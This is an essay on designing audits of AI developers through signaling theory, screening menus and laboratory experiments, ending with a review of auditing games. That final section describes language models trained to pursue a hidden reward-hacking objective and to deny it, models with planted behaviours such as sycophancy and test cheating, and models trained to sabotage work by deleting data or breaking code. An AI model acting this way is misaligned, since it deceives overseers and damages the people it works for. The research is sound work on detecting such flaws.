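These models assume that the informed party's evidence is fixed and costs nothing to show. The deep test in the running example violates this assumption because it costs unsafe developers more than safe ones, which is why commitment could add 2.6. The results fit better when the auditor reviews a developer's existing records, such as finished test reports and incident logs. Announcing consequences in advance adds little to that part of an audit, as long as the auditor can detect forged documents.

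The developer must also want the best possible rating whatever it knows. This is mostly plausible, but Hart and colleagues give an example where it fails. Half the professors are worth 60 and have no evidence, and the other half have evidence that they are worth 30. Those with bad evidence want a salary as close as possible to 50, because a higher one would bring unwelcome duties. Without commitment, everyone stays silent and gets 45. If the dean promises 75 for silence and 30 for bad evidence, those with bad evidence show it, since 30 is closer to 50 than 75 is. The dean then pays the wrong salary to one group instead of both. This works only if the dean keeps the promise to pay 75 to people known to be worth 60. An AI regime could create similar preferences if full clearance brought reporting duties or liability that an unsafe developer especially wanted to avoid.

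Glazer and Rubinstein also show that their result can fail when the listener has three actions instead of two, so it may not hold for an auditor that can clear, restrict or refuse a system. In their counterexample, commitment raises the listener's average payoff from 0.2 to 0.6. The listener's preferences are unusual, because in one of the two possible situations it ranks the speaker's favourite action first, the speaker's least favourite second and the one in between last.

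Hart and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that, whatever the principal believes, the principal's payoff rises with the reward up to a single best level and then falls. The auditor's preferences in the running example probably satisfy this condition. When a system has a 25% chance of being unsafe, clearance and refusal are equally good, and the condition requires only that restricted release be no worse than either. That holds if restricted release of a safe system is worth at least 3.3 to the public. But their theorem also assumes that rewards can vary smoothly, as salaries can, so it is only a guide when the auditor must choose among three verdicts.

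The last condition is that the informed party leans slightly towards the whole truth. This means that it reveals everything if hiding something would bring no higher reward, and that there is a tiny chance everything comes out anyway. Without this assumption, the dean might ignore all evidence, believing that any professor who shows an acceptance letter from one journal is hiding a rejection from another. No professor would then gain by showing anything, and the usual equilibrium refinements don't rule this out. AI developers may lean the other way, because publishing a full set of results could reveal trade secrets or help criminals.

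### Who controls the research

Of all these conditions, fixed evidence fits AI worst. Developers decide which tests to run, and the auditor's promises can affect that decision.

Suppose that 80% of systems are safe and that developers don't yet know whether their own system is. A free test would reveal this without error, and the auditor can see whether a developer has run it. An untested system is worth 20 to the public on average, so an auditor that hasn't committed to a rule in advance clears it. No developer runs the test, because doing so would reduce its chance of clearance from 100% to 80%. If the auditor could commit in advance to refusing every untested system, all developers would run the test, and the public would gain 80 per developer instead of 20.

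Commitment is worth 60 here, far more than in the example with the light check. It requires the auditor to refuse an untested system that is probably safe, which may be hard when the developer is prominent and customers are waiting.

Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, study this kind of problem when research accumulates over time. An informer, such as a drug company, pays for research to persuade an evaluator to approve its product. They compare regimes that differ in how far each side can commit and find that giving authority to the informer is best for society when research is expensive enough.

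Suppose that, in the original example with 30% of systems unsafe, the developer starts out knowing no more than the auditor, all its results are public, and it can stop its research whenever it likes. An auditor that isn't bound clears the system once the chance that it is unsafe falls to 25%. The developer therefore stops at that point, unless the research first proves the system unsafe. This gives the developer a 93% chance of clearance. The public gains nothing on average, because clearing a system with a 25% chance of being unsafe has an expected value of zero to the public.

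If the auditor commits to a stricter limit of 5%, the developer has to continue its research for longer. Its chance of clearance falls to 74%, and the public gains about 59 per developer. But if research up to that limit cost the developer more than 74 on average, it would not begin, and nobody would gain. The looser limit might still leave it a profit, which Henry and Ottaviani count as part of the benefit to society. For dangerous AI systems, the stricter limit seems worth the risk of deterring some developers, since the harm from a bad approval falls mostly on people other than the developer.

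### Signals backed by audits

The two designs can also be combined, with the developer taking a costly step to show that it is safe and the auditor still checking. *Signaling versus Auditing* (Bester, Lang and Li, 2021) adds this possibility to Spence's job-market model. Workers choose their education, competing firms post wages, and workers apply. A firm can then pay for an audit that reveals an applicant's productivity, but it can't commit in advance to auditing. Applicants who fail an audit end up slightly worse off than if they had taken an ordinary job from the start.

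A firm audits only if it is uncertain about its applicants. When education perfectly separates productive workers from less productive ones, the firm has nothing to learn from an audit, so audits occur only when some workers of both types choose the same level of education. Even when the firm is most uncertain, with half the applicants productive, an audit is worthwhile only if it costs less than a quarter of the difference in productivity between the two types.

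In Spence's example, workers have a productivity of 1 or 2, and education costs productive workers half as much. If 70% of workers are productive, the formulas in the model imply the following:

| Cost of an audit | Education of productive workers | What productive workers keep | Less productive workers who apply for the higher-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.25 | 1 for all | 1.50 | none |
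| 0.23 | 0.72 for about a quarter, none for the rest | 1.64 | all |
| 0.16 | none | 1.80 | 58% |
| 0.09 | none | 1.90 | 26% |
| 0.01 | none | 1.99 | 2% |

When audits are expensive, the outcome is the same as in Spence's model. As audits become cheaper, productive workers first get less education and then none, because they lose less by accepting a slightly lower wage that covers the price of an audit. When audits cost almost nothing, nearly everyone gets a job that matches their productivity.

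In the second row, firms audit some applicants without education and none with it. Less productive workers can benefit too, since some of them get the higher wage without an audit.

These results depend on the rule used to choose among equilibria. Bester and colleagues use a stricter version of the intuitive criterion that allows for intermediate beliefs. Under the ordinary version, the equilibrium in which all productive workers acquire education survives even if audits are almost free. Competition also forces the firms in this model to pass audit costs on to productive workers, whereas a public auditor of AI systems may have to pay for its own tests.

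The model suggests that safe developers would take fewer voluntary steps to prove they are safe if tests were better and cheaper. An observer might mistake this for declining interest in safety. The model also suggests that an auditor that can't commit in advance will always let through a few unsafe systems, because it would stop checking if there were none.

### Checking claims at random

An auditor that can commit in advance to checking some claims might deter false ones without checking them all. Suppose developers state whether their systems are safe, and the auditor can check a claim with a one-week test that is never wrong and costs the auditor 8. A developer caught making a false claim loses clearance and pays a penalty of 100. Testing has no other cost to the developer.

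An unsafe developer that lies gains 100 if the auditor doesn't check and loses 100 if the auditor does. Checking slightly more than half of all claims is therefore enough to deter it. The public gains 70 per developer, minus about 2.8 for the tests, which leaves about 67.2.

Without commitment, the auditor checks only if at least 2.7% of those who claim to be safe are lying, because a test costs 8 and prevents a loss of 300 when it exposes a lie. In equilibrium, about 6% of unsafe developers lie, the auditor checks half of all claims, and the public gains 64.2. Commitment again adds about 3. (All these figures are higher than the 44.6 in the first comparison because the test here is short and never errs.)

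The committed auditor has to check slightly more than half the claims, because at exactly half, unsafe developers are indifferent between lying and telling the truth. If they all lied, the average would fall from 67.2 to 21. An auditor of dangerous systems may not want to rely on theorists' common assumption that indifferent people do what the designer wants.

*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) makes the opposite assumption. The principal, such as a benefits agency or a bank, commits to a probability of auditing each kind of claim. The applicants then settle on whichever equilibrium is worst for the principal. In one example, every low-type applicant lies if the principal audits high claims less than a quarter of the time, and nobody lies if it audits them more often than that. The principal's payoff is 0.25 at an audit probability of exactly a quarter and almost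 1.875 just above it.

There may therefore be no exactly optimal policy, because the principal can always do slightly better by moving closer to the threshold but loses heavily on reaching it. Das and colleagues give a fast method for finding a policy as close to the best as the principal wants. They also prove that larger penalties and cheaper audits never hurt a principal that adjusts its policy to them.

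Adapting checks to the number of developers that claim to be safe can help when the number of audits is limited. It doesn't help when the auditor pays for each audit, as long as penalties rise proportionally no faster than rewards. Suppose there are 1,000 developers, 700 of them safe, and the auditor can run 400 tests. If only the safe developers claim to be safe, the auditor can check 57% of claims, which is enough to deter the rest from lying. If all 1,000 claim to be safe, it can check only 40%, and unsafe developers gain by lying. Both outcomes are equilibria. In the model, no policy can rule out the second outcome in this example unless the auditor can test at least half of all developers. Above that level, adapting the checks to the number of claims can rule it out.

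The model assumes that there are very many applicants and that audits always expose a lie. There are only a few frontier AI developers, so one more false claim can noticeably reduce the chance that the auditor checks each of the others. Imperfect tests are a more serious problem. If unsafe systems pass 60% of the time, an unsafe developer facing a penalty of 100 can expect to gain 20 from lying, even if the auditor checks every claim.

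Uncertainty about which test the auditor will run can also deter lies. *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) models a speaker who makes a claim about two aspects of a situation to a listener who can check at most one. If the speaker knew which aspect the listener would check, the listener could learn nothing from the claim about the other. By choosing at random, the listener can learn more from the claim than it eventually verifies. Glazer and Rubinstein note in their later paper that the best rule here doesn't require commitment either. An auditor with time to test only one of biology and hacking should therefore ask the developer about both, and keep its choice secret until the developer has answered.

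### Who buys the test, and from whom

In the job market with audits, the uninformed side buys the information. A developer could buy a certificate instead. Stahl and Strausz (2017), in *Certification and Market Transparency*, compared the two arrangements in a market where a monopolist knows its product's quality and buyers don't. When buyers purchase certification, the seller signals quality through the product's price, and buyers decide whether to check. Bester and colleagues report that Stahl and Strausz found certification more efficient when the seller buys it.

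The running example shows one way this can happen. Suppose the perfect one-week test costs 8 to whoever orders it, and there are no other costs or penalties. If developers order it, only safe ones do, because an unsafe developer would be paying for a test it is certain to fail. The auditor can infer that everyone else is unsafe. The average cost is 5.6 per developer, and the benefit after costs is 64.4. If the auditor orders the tests and wants the same certainty, it has to test everyone, which costs 8 per developer and leaves 62. This comparison assumes that a developer who pays for the test can't influence the result.

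A market can have no equilibrium when those who set the tests compete, as Rothschild and Stiglitz found for insurers with few high-risk customers. In the last section's insurance example, this happens when fewer than about 13% of customers are high-risk.

Competing private auditors could fail in a different way. Suppose that 80% of systems are safe and the public accepts any certificate if at least 75% of its holders have safe systems. A safe developer nets 80 under the four-week menu. A rival auditor that certified everyone without a test would let it net 100 and would attract every developer. Offering a short test wouldn't bring the safe developers back, because the untested certificate would already get them cleared and a more reliable one would be worth no more to them. The market would settle on a certificate that doesn't distinguish safe systems from unsafe ones. If customers paid more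 for a system the surer they were of its safety, a short test could attract safe developers again, and the instability that Rothschild and Stiglitz found in insurance could return.

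## Experiments that compare the two orders of moves

In theory, an auditor who can commit to a menu of options does at least as well as one who waits for developers to prove their systems are safe. But people playing these games often miss the predicted outcome, and the order of moves may affect by how much. When the auditor moves first, a developer only has to compare the options on the menu instead of guessing how the auditor will interpret its move, although the auditor then has the harder job of writing those options.

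In *Job-market signaling and screening*, Kübler, Müller and Normann (2008) had people play the same game in both orders. The subjects played workers and employers rather than developers and auditors, but the experiment is the most direct comparison of the two designs.

### A job market played both ways

The game is a small version of Spence's job market. A worker knows their own ability, which is equally likely to be 10 or 50. The worker can make an investment that doesn't raise ability and costs 9 for a high-ability worker but 45 for a low-ability one. Two or three employers, who can't see the worker's ability, offer wages between 0 and 60. The highest bidder hires the worker and earns the worker's ability minus the wage.

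In the signaling version, the worker decides whether to invest, and the employers see the decision before they bid. In the screening version, each employer first names two wages, one for a worker who invests and one for a worker who doesn't. The worker sees the best offer of each kind and then chooses.

Both versions have an equilibrium in which only high-ability workers invest, and employers pay 50 to those who invest and 10 to those who don't. A low-ability worker who invested would keep only 5. The signaling version also has a pooling equilibrium, in which nobody invests and everyone earns 30, although the intuitive criterion rules it out. The screening version has no pooling equilibrium, so it should separate workers at least as well.

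Kübler and colleagues ran 12 sessions with 126 people at Royal Holloway, University of London, with three for each combination of order and number of employers. Each session lasted 48 rounds. People took turns as workers and employers, and the computer formed new groups at random every round, which made it hard to build a reputation. After each round, the computer showed everyone in a group the worker's ability, the worker's choice and the wage offers. Participants earned an average of £9.40 in about an hour and a half.

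By the last six or eight rounds, workers and employers had moved towards the separating equilibrium without reaching it:

| Last rounds | Signaling, 2 employers | Signaling, 3 employers | Screening, 2 employers | Screening, 3 employers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-ability workers who invested | 65% | 83% | 92% | 62% |
| Low-ability workers who invested | 0% | 8% | 15% | 0% |
| Average wage with investment (predicted 50) | 29 | 41 | 41 | 43 |
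| Average wage without investment (predicted 10) | 14 | 20 | 22 | 27 |
| Separating outcomes | 53% | 54% | 43% | 39% |
| Pooling outcomes | 4% | 18% | 25% | 50% |
| Neither | 43% | 28% | 32% | 11% |

The published paper concludes that signaling produced significantly more separating outcomes than screening, the opposite of what one would expect from the theory. Separation was incomplete in both.

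### What counted as separation

That conclusion depends on how Kübler and colleagues classified outcomes. They counted an outcome as separating if a low-ability worker didn't invest and earned less than 20, or if a high-ability worker invested and kept at least 40 after paying for the investment. They counted an outcome as pooling if a worker of either type didn't invest and earned between 20 and 40.

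The definition of separating and pooling outcomes combines what workers did with what employers paid them. A high-ability worker who invested and got a wage of 45 kept 36 after the cost of investing, so the outcome counted as neither separating nor pooling, even though investing had set that worker apart. A low-ability worker who didn't invest and got 25 counted as pooling. Wages for workers who didn't invest were higher under screening, and Kübler and colleagues give this as an important reason why screening produced a lower share of separating outcomes.

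An auditor would care more about whether workers' choices reveal their type, and the two orders did equally well on this measure. Suppose an observer guesses that workers who invest have high ability and the others have low ability. With equal numbers of each type, the investment rates in the table imply that the observer would be right under signaling 83% of the time with two employers and 88% with three. Under screening, the corresponding figures are 89% and 81%. Both orders average about 85%. Kübler and colleagues likewise found no significant difference in investment between the two orders.

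The statistical evidence is also weaker than the published summary suggests. The reported test compares all three kinds of outcome at once, and its results match a calculation that assumes 100 outcomes per treatment. In the last rounds, the design yields only 72 per treatment with two employers and 54 with three. With these counts, the overall pattern still differs between signaling and screening (*p* is about 0.002 in both cases, where *p* is the probability of a difference at least this large if the order of moves had no effect). But the difference comes mostly from the pooling outcomes. For the share of separating outcomes alone, *p* is about 0.24 with two employers and 0.12 with three. Even these figures treat every outcome as independent, although the same 27 or 36 people produced all the outcomes in each treatment.

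Over all 48 rounds, signaling had more separating outcomes than screening with two employers (42% against 37%) but fewer with three (38% against 41%). Kübler and colleagues say their results hold for the second half of the experiment, so any advantage of signaling seems to have appeared only after people practised.

*Job market signaling and screening* (Kübler, Müller and Normann, 2004), a discussion paper dated November 2003, is an earlier draft that described the same experiment more favourably. It reported "a strong tendency to separate" in all treatments and concluded that, with enough competition between employers, it doesn't matter who moves first. The published version emphasizes that separation was incomplete, and it adds the classification of outcomes on which the finding of an advantage for signaling depends. The draft had already reported a small difference in favour of signaling,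 since all six signaling sessions ended with clear separation, compared with five of the six screening sessions.

The draft also reports that in the second half of the experiment, 54 of the 126 participants always invested when they had high ability and never when they had low ability, as the separating equilibrium requires. Another 17 never invested. Separation was therefore incomplete because participants played differently from one another, though many of them understood the game.

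### The Jena experiment

Changing the order of moves also changes the instructions and the number of decisions each player makes, so a difference in results might come from one version being harder to understand. *Sorting via Screening versus Signaling* (Güth and Winter, 2013), a University of Jena working paper, avoided this problem by using one game format for both designs. All subjects read the same instructions, and only the payoffs distinguished signaling from screening.

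The two designs had the same equilibrium outcomes. But Güth and Winter predicted that when people departed from equilibrium, sorting would waste more under signaling than under screening, and their experiment confirmed this.

Their main finding is about waste, while Kübler and colleagues' is about how often types separated. A design could separate more people and also waste more, so the finding neither confirms nor contradicts the earlier claim that signaling separates better. It does give a reason to prefer a menu when developers and auditors are likely to make mistakes, because those mistakes might be more wasteful under developer-led disclosure.

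### Signals that the receiver sees imperfectly

Employers in these games see exactly whether a worker has invested. Auditors rarely have such exact information, because a test result depends partly on luck. *Signaling in Deterministic and Stochastic Settings* (Jeitschko and Normann, 2011) compares clear and noisy signals in a game where the worker always moves first.

The worker takes a test before a manager decides whether to hire them. Low-ability workers would naturally put in an effort of 40 and high-ability workers 50, and deviating from that level lowers their payoff by half the square of the deviation. The worker gets 100 if hired. The manager gets 100 for hiring a high-ability worker or turning away a low-ability one. In half the sessions, the manager saw the worker's exact effort. In the others, the manager saw the effort plus a random error with a standard deviation of 5, which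 the computer added.

When a third of workers have high ability and the signal is clear, high-ability workers should raise their effort to 54.1 to deter imitation, and low-ability workers should stay at 40. When two thirds have high ability, everyone should choose 50 and get hired. This is the same kind of pooling as in the running example with 80% safe systems.

Noise removes the pooling equilibrium. A high-ability worker who chooses an effort of 50 may now appear to have chosen only 45, so a little extra effort always improves the chance of being hired, and a low-ability worker has a similar motive. In the only equilibrium, both types exceed their natural effort, but by different amounts.

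Jeitschko and Normann tested this with 160 people at the University of Bonn, who played 40 rounds with changing partners and roles. The results come from the second half, with predictions in brackets:

| Share with high ability | Signal | Effort of low types | Effort of high types | Low types hired | High types hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | clear | 44.3 (40.0) | 51.6 (54.1) | 23% (0%) | 61% (100%) |
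| One third | noisy | 45.2 (42.5) | 52.8 (55.0) | 27% (6%) | 61% (83%) |
| Two thirds | clear | 46.9 (50.0) | 51.0 (50.0) | 47% (100%) | 86% (100%) |
| Two thirds | noisy | 45.7 (48.0) | 51.5 (54.0) | 57% (49%) | 83% (88%) |

Noise encouraged signaling. Workers exceeded their natural effort 63% of the time with noisy signals and 48% with clear ones. When two thirds of workers had high ability, the gap in effort between high- and low-ability workers was 5.8 with noise and 4.0 without, a difference that was borderline statistically significant.

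The extra signaling didn't help the managers, though. Judging from the hiring rates, they made the right decision 72% and 75% of the time with clear signals, and 69% and 70% with noisy ones. A manager who ignored the signal and always assumed the more common type would have been right 67% of the time. An auditor should therefore be wary of judging a regime by how much effort developers put into proving themselves, because when the test is noisy, developers may work harder while the auditor learns less.

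Jeitschko and Normann also describe an experiment by de Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011), which varied the amount of noise. People spent more on signals as noise increased. They also separated at low levels of noise, where the theory has no separating equilibrium.

### How well people write menus

Employers in the screening version of the job market compete with each other and can set only the wages for two fixed options. A regulator would have more freedom. Hoppe and Schmitz (2013), in *Do Sellers Offer Menus of Contracts to Separate Buyer Types?*, studied a single seller who chooses the menu and must honor the offer.

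The seller can supply good A or the inferior good B at no cost. Half of the buyers value A at 100 and B at 40. The others value A at 40 and B at 30. If the seller offered only A, it could charge 40 and sell to everyone, or charge 100 and lose the second group. It does better by offering A at 90 and B at 30, which earns an average of 60 per buyer. High-value buyers gain 10 from either good at these prices, so they have no reason to switch from A to B. In audit terms, B corresponds to the light check with restricted release.

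Hoppe and Schmitz recruited 954 students at the University of Cologne for several versions of the experiment. Each person took part in only one round, so nobody could learn from experience, but 74 of the 104 sellers in this version still offered a menu. Of those menus, 66 would have separated the types of buyer if buyers cared only about their own gain.

Buyers mostly chose as intended. Of the high-value buyers who received a menu, 80% bought A and the rest bought B. Of the low-value buyers, 64% bought B, 8% bought A and 28% bought nothing. Sellers earned about half of the predicted 60, mainly because they charged an average of 58 for A instead of 90 and some buyers refused.

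The sellers also seemed to understand when a menu was worth offering. In a second version, low-value buyers valued A at 70, so the best strategy was to sell only A, at 70. The share of sellers who offered a menu fell to 37%.

*An Experiment on Screening When Employees Choose Their Productivity* (Kirstein and Bleich, 2008) added an earlier stage in which workers could invest to become more productive. The employer then offered a menu of contracts without knowing who had invested. Employers often offered the optimal contracts, but gave their workers a larger share of the profits than theory predicts. More workers invested than expected, and the investment paid off. AI developers can similarly make their systems safer before an audit if they expect it to be worthwhile.

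### Insurance and credit markets

Menus worked less reliably when insurers had to compete. In *Screening equilibria in experimental markets*, Posey and Yavas (2007) ran three sessions with enough high-risk buyers for theory to predict separation, and three with fewer, for which it predicted pooling. Behaviour moved towards the prediction in both sets of sessions. Because the buyers were simulated, the experiment shows that people can learn to write suitable insurance policies, but it did not test whether real customers would choose correctly among them.

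*Competitive Insurance Markets and Adverse Selection in the Lab* (Riahi, Lévy-Garboua and Montmarquette, 2010) reports two experiments with real customers. In the first, insurers could offer only full cover. The fair premium was 20 for a low-risk client and 60 for a high-risk one. Theory predicted that low-risk clients would leave the market, and some did. The second experiment added a cheaper policy with a deductible, which should have brought low-risk clients back and separated the two groups. But the share of low-risk clients without insurance didn't fall significantly, and the two groups pooled.

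The clients' choices seem to have caused the problem. Some high-risk clients refused full insurance even below its fair price, while some low-risk clients paid more than the insurance should have been worth to them. Riahi and colleagues had controlled for attitudes to risk, so they attribute this to distorted perceptions of probability. If high-risk people underestimate their risk and low-risk people overestimate theirs, the groups' perceived risks will be closer than their actual risks, making it harder for a menu to separate them.

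In a credit-market experiment by Asparouhova (2006), which Riahi and colleagues review, lenders and borrowers reached a separating outcome when there were enough high-risk entrepreneurs, but the market had trouble reaching a stable outcome when there were too few. This is roughly what Rothschild and Stiglitz's model predicts.

### Why separation fell short

Lack of experience is one clear cause of poor screening. Shapira and Venezia (1999), in *Experimental Tests of Self-Selection and Screening in Insurance Decisions*, found no screening in single-stage experiments without feedback. Their subjects did better after gaining experience over several stages and being taught the relevant theories. But experience isn't always necessary. Hoppe and Schmitz's sellers wrote good menus in a single round, though they had an easier task, with two goods, known valuations and no competitors.

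Early mistakes can also persist. In the first rounds of the job-market experiment, investing cost 9 but raised wages by less than that in every treatment. High-ability workers who invested lost money on average, and some stopped. Employers then had reason to pay workers who hadn't invested more than 10, the value the separating equilibrium assumes for them, because some had high ability. In the last rounds of the signaling treatment with two employers, these workers were worth about 20 on average. By then the extra wage for investing had risen to between 16 and 21, so investing was profitable, but more than a third of the high-ability workers in that treatment still didn't invest.

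In an audit regime, early disappointments could have the same effect. If the first safe developers to take the deep test gained little from it, other safe developers might choose the light check. The auditor would learn that some developers who choose the light check have safe systems, and might then treat that choice more leniently.

Employers were also too cautious about rewarding investment. They earned more from workers who had invested than from those who hadn't, although competition should have reduced both profits to zero. Kübler and colleagues tentatively suggest that employers feared losses. An employer who pays 50 to a worker who turns out to have an ability of 10 loses 40, while one who pays 15 loses only 5. An auditor has a similar reason for caution, because clearing an unsafe system does far more harm than refusing a safe one. But if the auditor hesitates to fully clear even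 developers who pass the deep test, safe developers have less reason to take it.

Menus may also give little feedback on options that nobody chooses, a weakness none of these experiments isolated. An employer in the screening game sets two wages, but the worker accepts at most one, so the employer loses no money if the other is badly chosen. An auditor might likewise offer a package for years that no developer takes, and never learn whether its terms were too harsh or no developer was suited to it. Signaling has a similar problem, since an employer learns nothing about workers who invest until one does.

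Fairness matters when one side can make a final offer. Low-value buyers in the Cologne experiment rejected about 28% of menus, almost the same rate as in a version where the seller knew they were low-value buyers, so hidden information wasn't the main cause of the rejections. When a computer played the buyer and accepted any profitable offer, as many sellers offered menus as before, but at prices much closer to the predicted ones. Hoppe and Schmitz conclude that sellers understood the game and had lowered their prices for human buyers because they expected people to reject offers that left them little.

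Kübler and colleagues suggest in their 2003 draft that some people may also have avoided investing because they disliked waste. In the job market, separation benefits nobody overall. Workers earn 30 on average in the pooling equilibrium but only 25.5 in the separating one, because of what they spend on investing. Developers might be more willing to accept the burden of an audit, since telling safe systems from unsafe ones is useful to the public.

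Finally, small mistakes cost the players very little. In the experiment with noisy signals, workers' average effort gave them expected earnings at most 5.6% below those from the best choice. Jeitschko and Normann think this explains why behaviour didn't converge faster. In a market experiment by Miller and Plott (1985), which the 2003 draft describes, separation was more common when signals were relatively expensive. An auditor can make mistakes less likely by giving developers a clearer reason to choose correctly. In the running example, where unsafe systems pass the deep test 60% of the time, a penalty of 100 leaves an unsafe developer indifferent between the light check and the deep test. Raising it to 150 makes the deep test 20 worse than the light check for that developer, and lowers a safe developer's average payoff by only 2.5.

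### How far the results apply to AI audits

No published experiment appears to have compared the two designs with people or language models playing AI developers and auditors. The case for applying these results to AI therefore depends on how closely the laboratory games resemble an audit.

#### One auditor or several

The job market differs most from an audit by a single regulator in that employers compete for workers. Workers received the highest bid, which often came from the most optimistic employer. In the last rounds of screening with three employers, the 2003 draft reports that workers who hadn't invested received an average offer of 17 but an average wage of 29. Such high wages turned many outcomes that would otherwise have been separating into pooling ones. The apparent disadvantage of screening might therefore disappear with a single regulator, which has no rival bidders, but it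 could return if private auditors competed for clients.

The experiments with one seller or employer are a better guide to a regulator's situation, and their results are more encouraging for menus. *(Non)exclusive Contracting under Adverse Selection* varied the market power of the sellers, who write the contracts, from monopoly to competition in which customers could buy from several sellers at once. Its subjects came very close to equilibrium play, even in the more complex markets. When a customer's type also affected the seller's costs, letting customers buy from several sellers kept many low-type customers out of the market, whereas limiting each customer to one seller only distorted their trades. This suggests that rules on how many auditors a developer may use could matter as much as who moves first.

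#### Few developers and repeated dealings

Reputation should matter more in audits than in the job-market experiment, because frontier developers return to the same auditors with each new system, while the experiment's groups changed every round.

However, developers and auditors will have fewer chances to learn than the laboratory subjects did. A company that submitted four systems a year would need 12 years to complete 48 rounds. The subjects also found out the worker's true ability every time, whereas an auditor may never find out whether a system it refused was safe. Behaviour in the early rounds may therefore be a better guide to a new audit regime than behaviour in the last ones. The auditor could make up for some of the missing experience by explaining the menu carefully and publishing what happened to earlier applicants, as far as confidentiality allows.

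#### High stakes and advisers

A student who chooses wrongly loses a few pence, while a developer could lose a product launch. Companies also have lawyers and economists to work out which option is best. Jeitschko and Normann cite experiments by Cooper and Kagel in which teams of two played signaling games much more strategically than individuals did. Careless errors and rejections out of resentment should therefore be less common among AI developers than among students.

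But better strategy helps unsafe developers too. In the job market, a low-ability worker couldn't gain by investing, so a clever one would refrain. If an auditor sets a penalty too low, however, a clever unsafe developer will notice and take the deep test, while a naive one might not. So skilled players improve a menu's results if it is well designed and worsen them if it isn't.

Advisers can't remove every error, because some players in the insurance experiments misjudged their own risk. Developers can also misjudge their own systems. Safe and unsafe developers might then choose the same package, and neither higher stakes nor better advice about the menu would correct the misjudgment.

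#### Promises and tests

In the job-market and Cologne experiments, the computer enforced every offer. Employers couldn't withdraw a wage after seeing who had accepted it, and sellers couldn't raise a price. The results therefore apply to auditors who are already bound to their menus, and don't show whether an auditor would keep its promises.

These two experiments also ended when the informed side made its choice. They included no fallible test with a penalty for failure, so they couldn't show whether unsafe developers avoid a test they expect to fail, which is what makes menus most attractive in the running example. A new experiment could easily add such a test and penalty. A single auditor would face developers who know only the probability that their systems are safe. Developers would volunteer for tests in some sessions and choose from a menu in others. The experimenters would also vary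 whether the auditor could ignore the consequences it had announced.

Students could play this game for modest pay, and language models could play thousands of rounds at low cost. The models' choices might expose loopholes in a menu before an auditor used it, but they would be weaker evidence of what companies would do, since a model that recognizes Spence's game may just repeat the textbook answer.

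## Whether present tests can tell unsafe models from safe ones

Developer-led disclosure and menus of tests both depend on tests that unsafe systems fail more often than safe ones. The running example assumed that safe systems pass 95% of the time and unsafe ones 20% or 60%. To measure such rates for real tests, researchers build models with known flaws. In a *blind auditing game*, one team gives a model a flaw, and other people try to find it without being told what it is.

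An auditor needs such a game to measure both how often the tests detect a flawed model and how often they wrongly flag a sound one. Some of the best-known games measure only the first.

### Four teams and one hidden objective

Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes a game that later researchers have built on. The game used Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model. Developers often train such models with a *reward model*, a second AI that scores answers roughly as a human judge would. The researchers invented 52 errors, such as giving high marks to any recipe that contains chocolate, and taught Haiku that reward models make them. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the errors. It exploited the other five too, which suggests that it had learned a general objective of doing whatever reward models score highly. The researchers also trained it not to admit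 to this objective.

Four teams investigated the model. To win, a team had to explain what caused the odd behaviour and list the other behaviours with the same cause. Three teams succeeded, and the best needed only one researcher for 90 minutes. All three found the small part of the training data that described the errors.

The losing team had no access to the training data and, according to Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, only API access to the model, which let it send queries and read the answers. The game alone therefore can't show whether the data or access to the model's internals made the difference. A follow-up suggests it was the data. The best team had found the key documents by examining the model's internals, but an ordinary search of the training data for text about AI misbehaviour worked equally well. Anthropic warns that a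 few documents may not explain what is wrong with a real model. The game also couldn't measure false alarms, because every team received the same flawed model.

### AuditBench

Human auditors are scarce, and they can't repeat an auditing game once they know the answer. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced them with an AI agent in *AuditBench* and built 56 flawed models for it to investigate. The models have 14 hidden behaviours between them, such as deferring to users who are wrong, or giving Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise.

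Sheshadri and colleagues made four versions of each behaviour. They instilled it with either sample conversations or documents describing it, and then used either a weaker or a stronger method to train the model not to confess. Before that last step, the document-trained models confessed on about 51% of prompts. The stronger method cut this to about 2%.

The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was investigating, and usually had one extra tool. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools.

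| What the agent could use besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion (the model continues a text instead of answering), with a second AI writing varied inputs | 58.0% |
| User sampling (the model writes the user's side of a conversation), with the same help | 53.2% |
| Prefilling (the auditor writes the start of the model's answer), with the same help | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
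| Any one of these three techniques without help | about 35% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

How the models were trained mattered as much as the tool. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time with the easiest group of models, which were trained on documents and had the weaker training against confession. It succeeded 22.2% of the time with the hardest group, which were trained on conversations and had the stronger training against confession. With that group, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which group a real unsafe model would resemble.

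Part of the shortfall came from the auditing agent rather than its tools. In two thirds of the runs where the agent had text completion without help, it never used the tool. In another case, the agent was investigating a model that cheated on coding tests, and a tool's output pointed to programming competitions, but the agent asked only general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable agent might do better with the same access.

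An auditor deciding on clearance could not use even the 58% figure as a detection rate, because the agent knew that every model had a planted behaviour and only had to identify it, with ten guesses. A real auditor first has to decide whether there is anything to find. AuditBench includes no sound models, so it does not measure how often the agent would wrongly flag one.

### Catching saboteurs that don't hide

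Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested both safe and unsafe models in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's own work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and added two benign versions. They didn't train the saboteurs to evade an audit. Petri ran a lighter version of Anthropic's usual pre-release audit on the models, producing about 2,100 transcripts. A researcher then had two hours to judge the models with Petri's help.

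He identified all five correctly. He put the probability that the model was trying to sabotage the company above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model. Petri's own summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its transcripts contained clear evidence against the other two, but that evidence was hard to spot among thousands of examples of milder misbehaviour, which the benign versions also showed. He found it by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

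This is the best result of the games, but it rests on only three saboteurs. An audit that missed 60% of such saboteurs would still catch all three about 6% of the time. The auditor also worked for the developer and does the same job in its real audits, so an outsider might not do as well.

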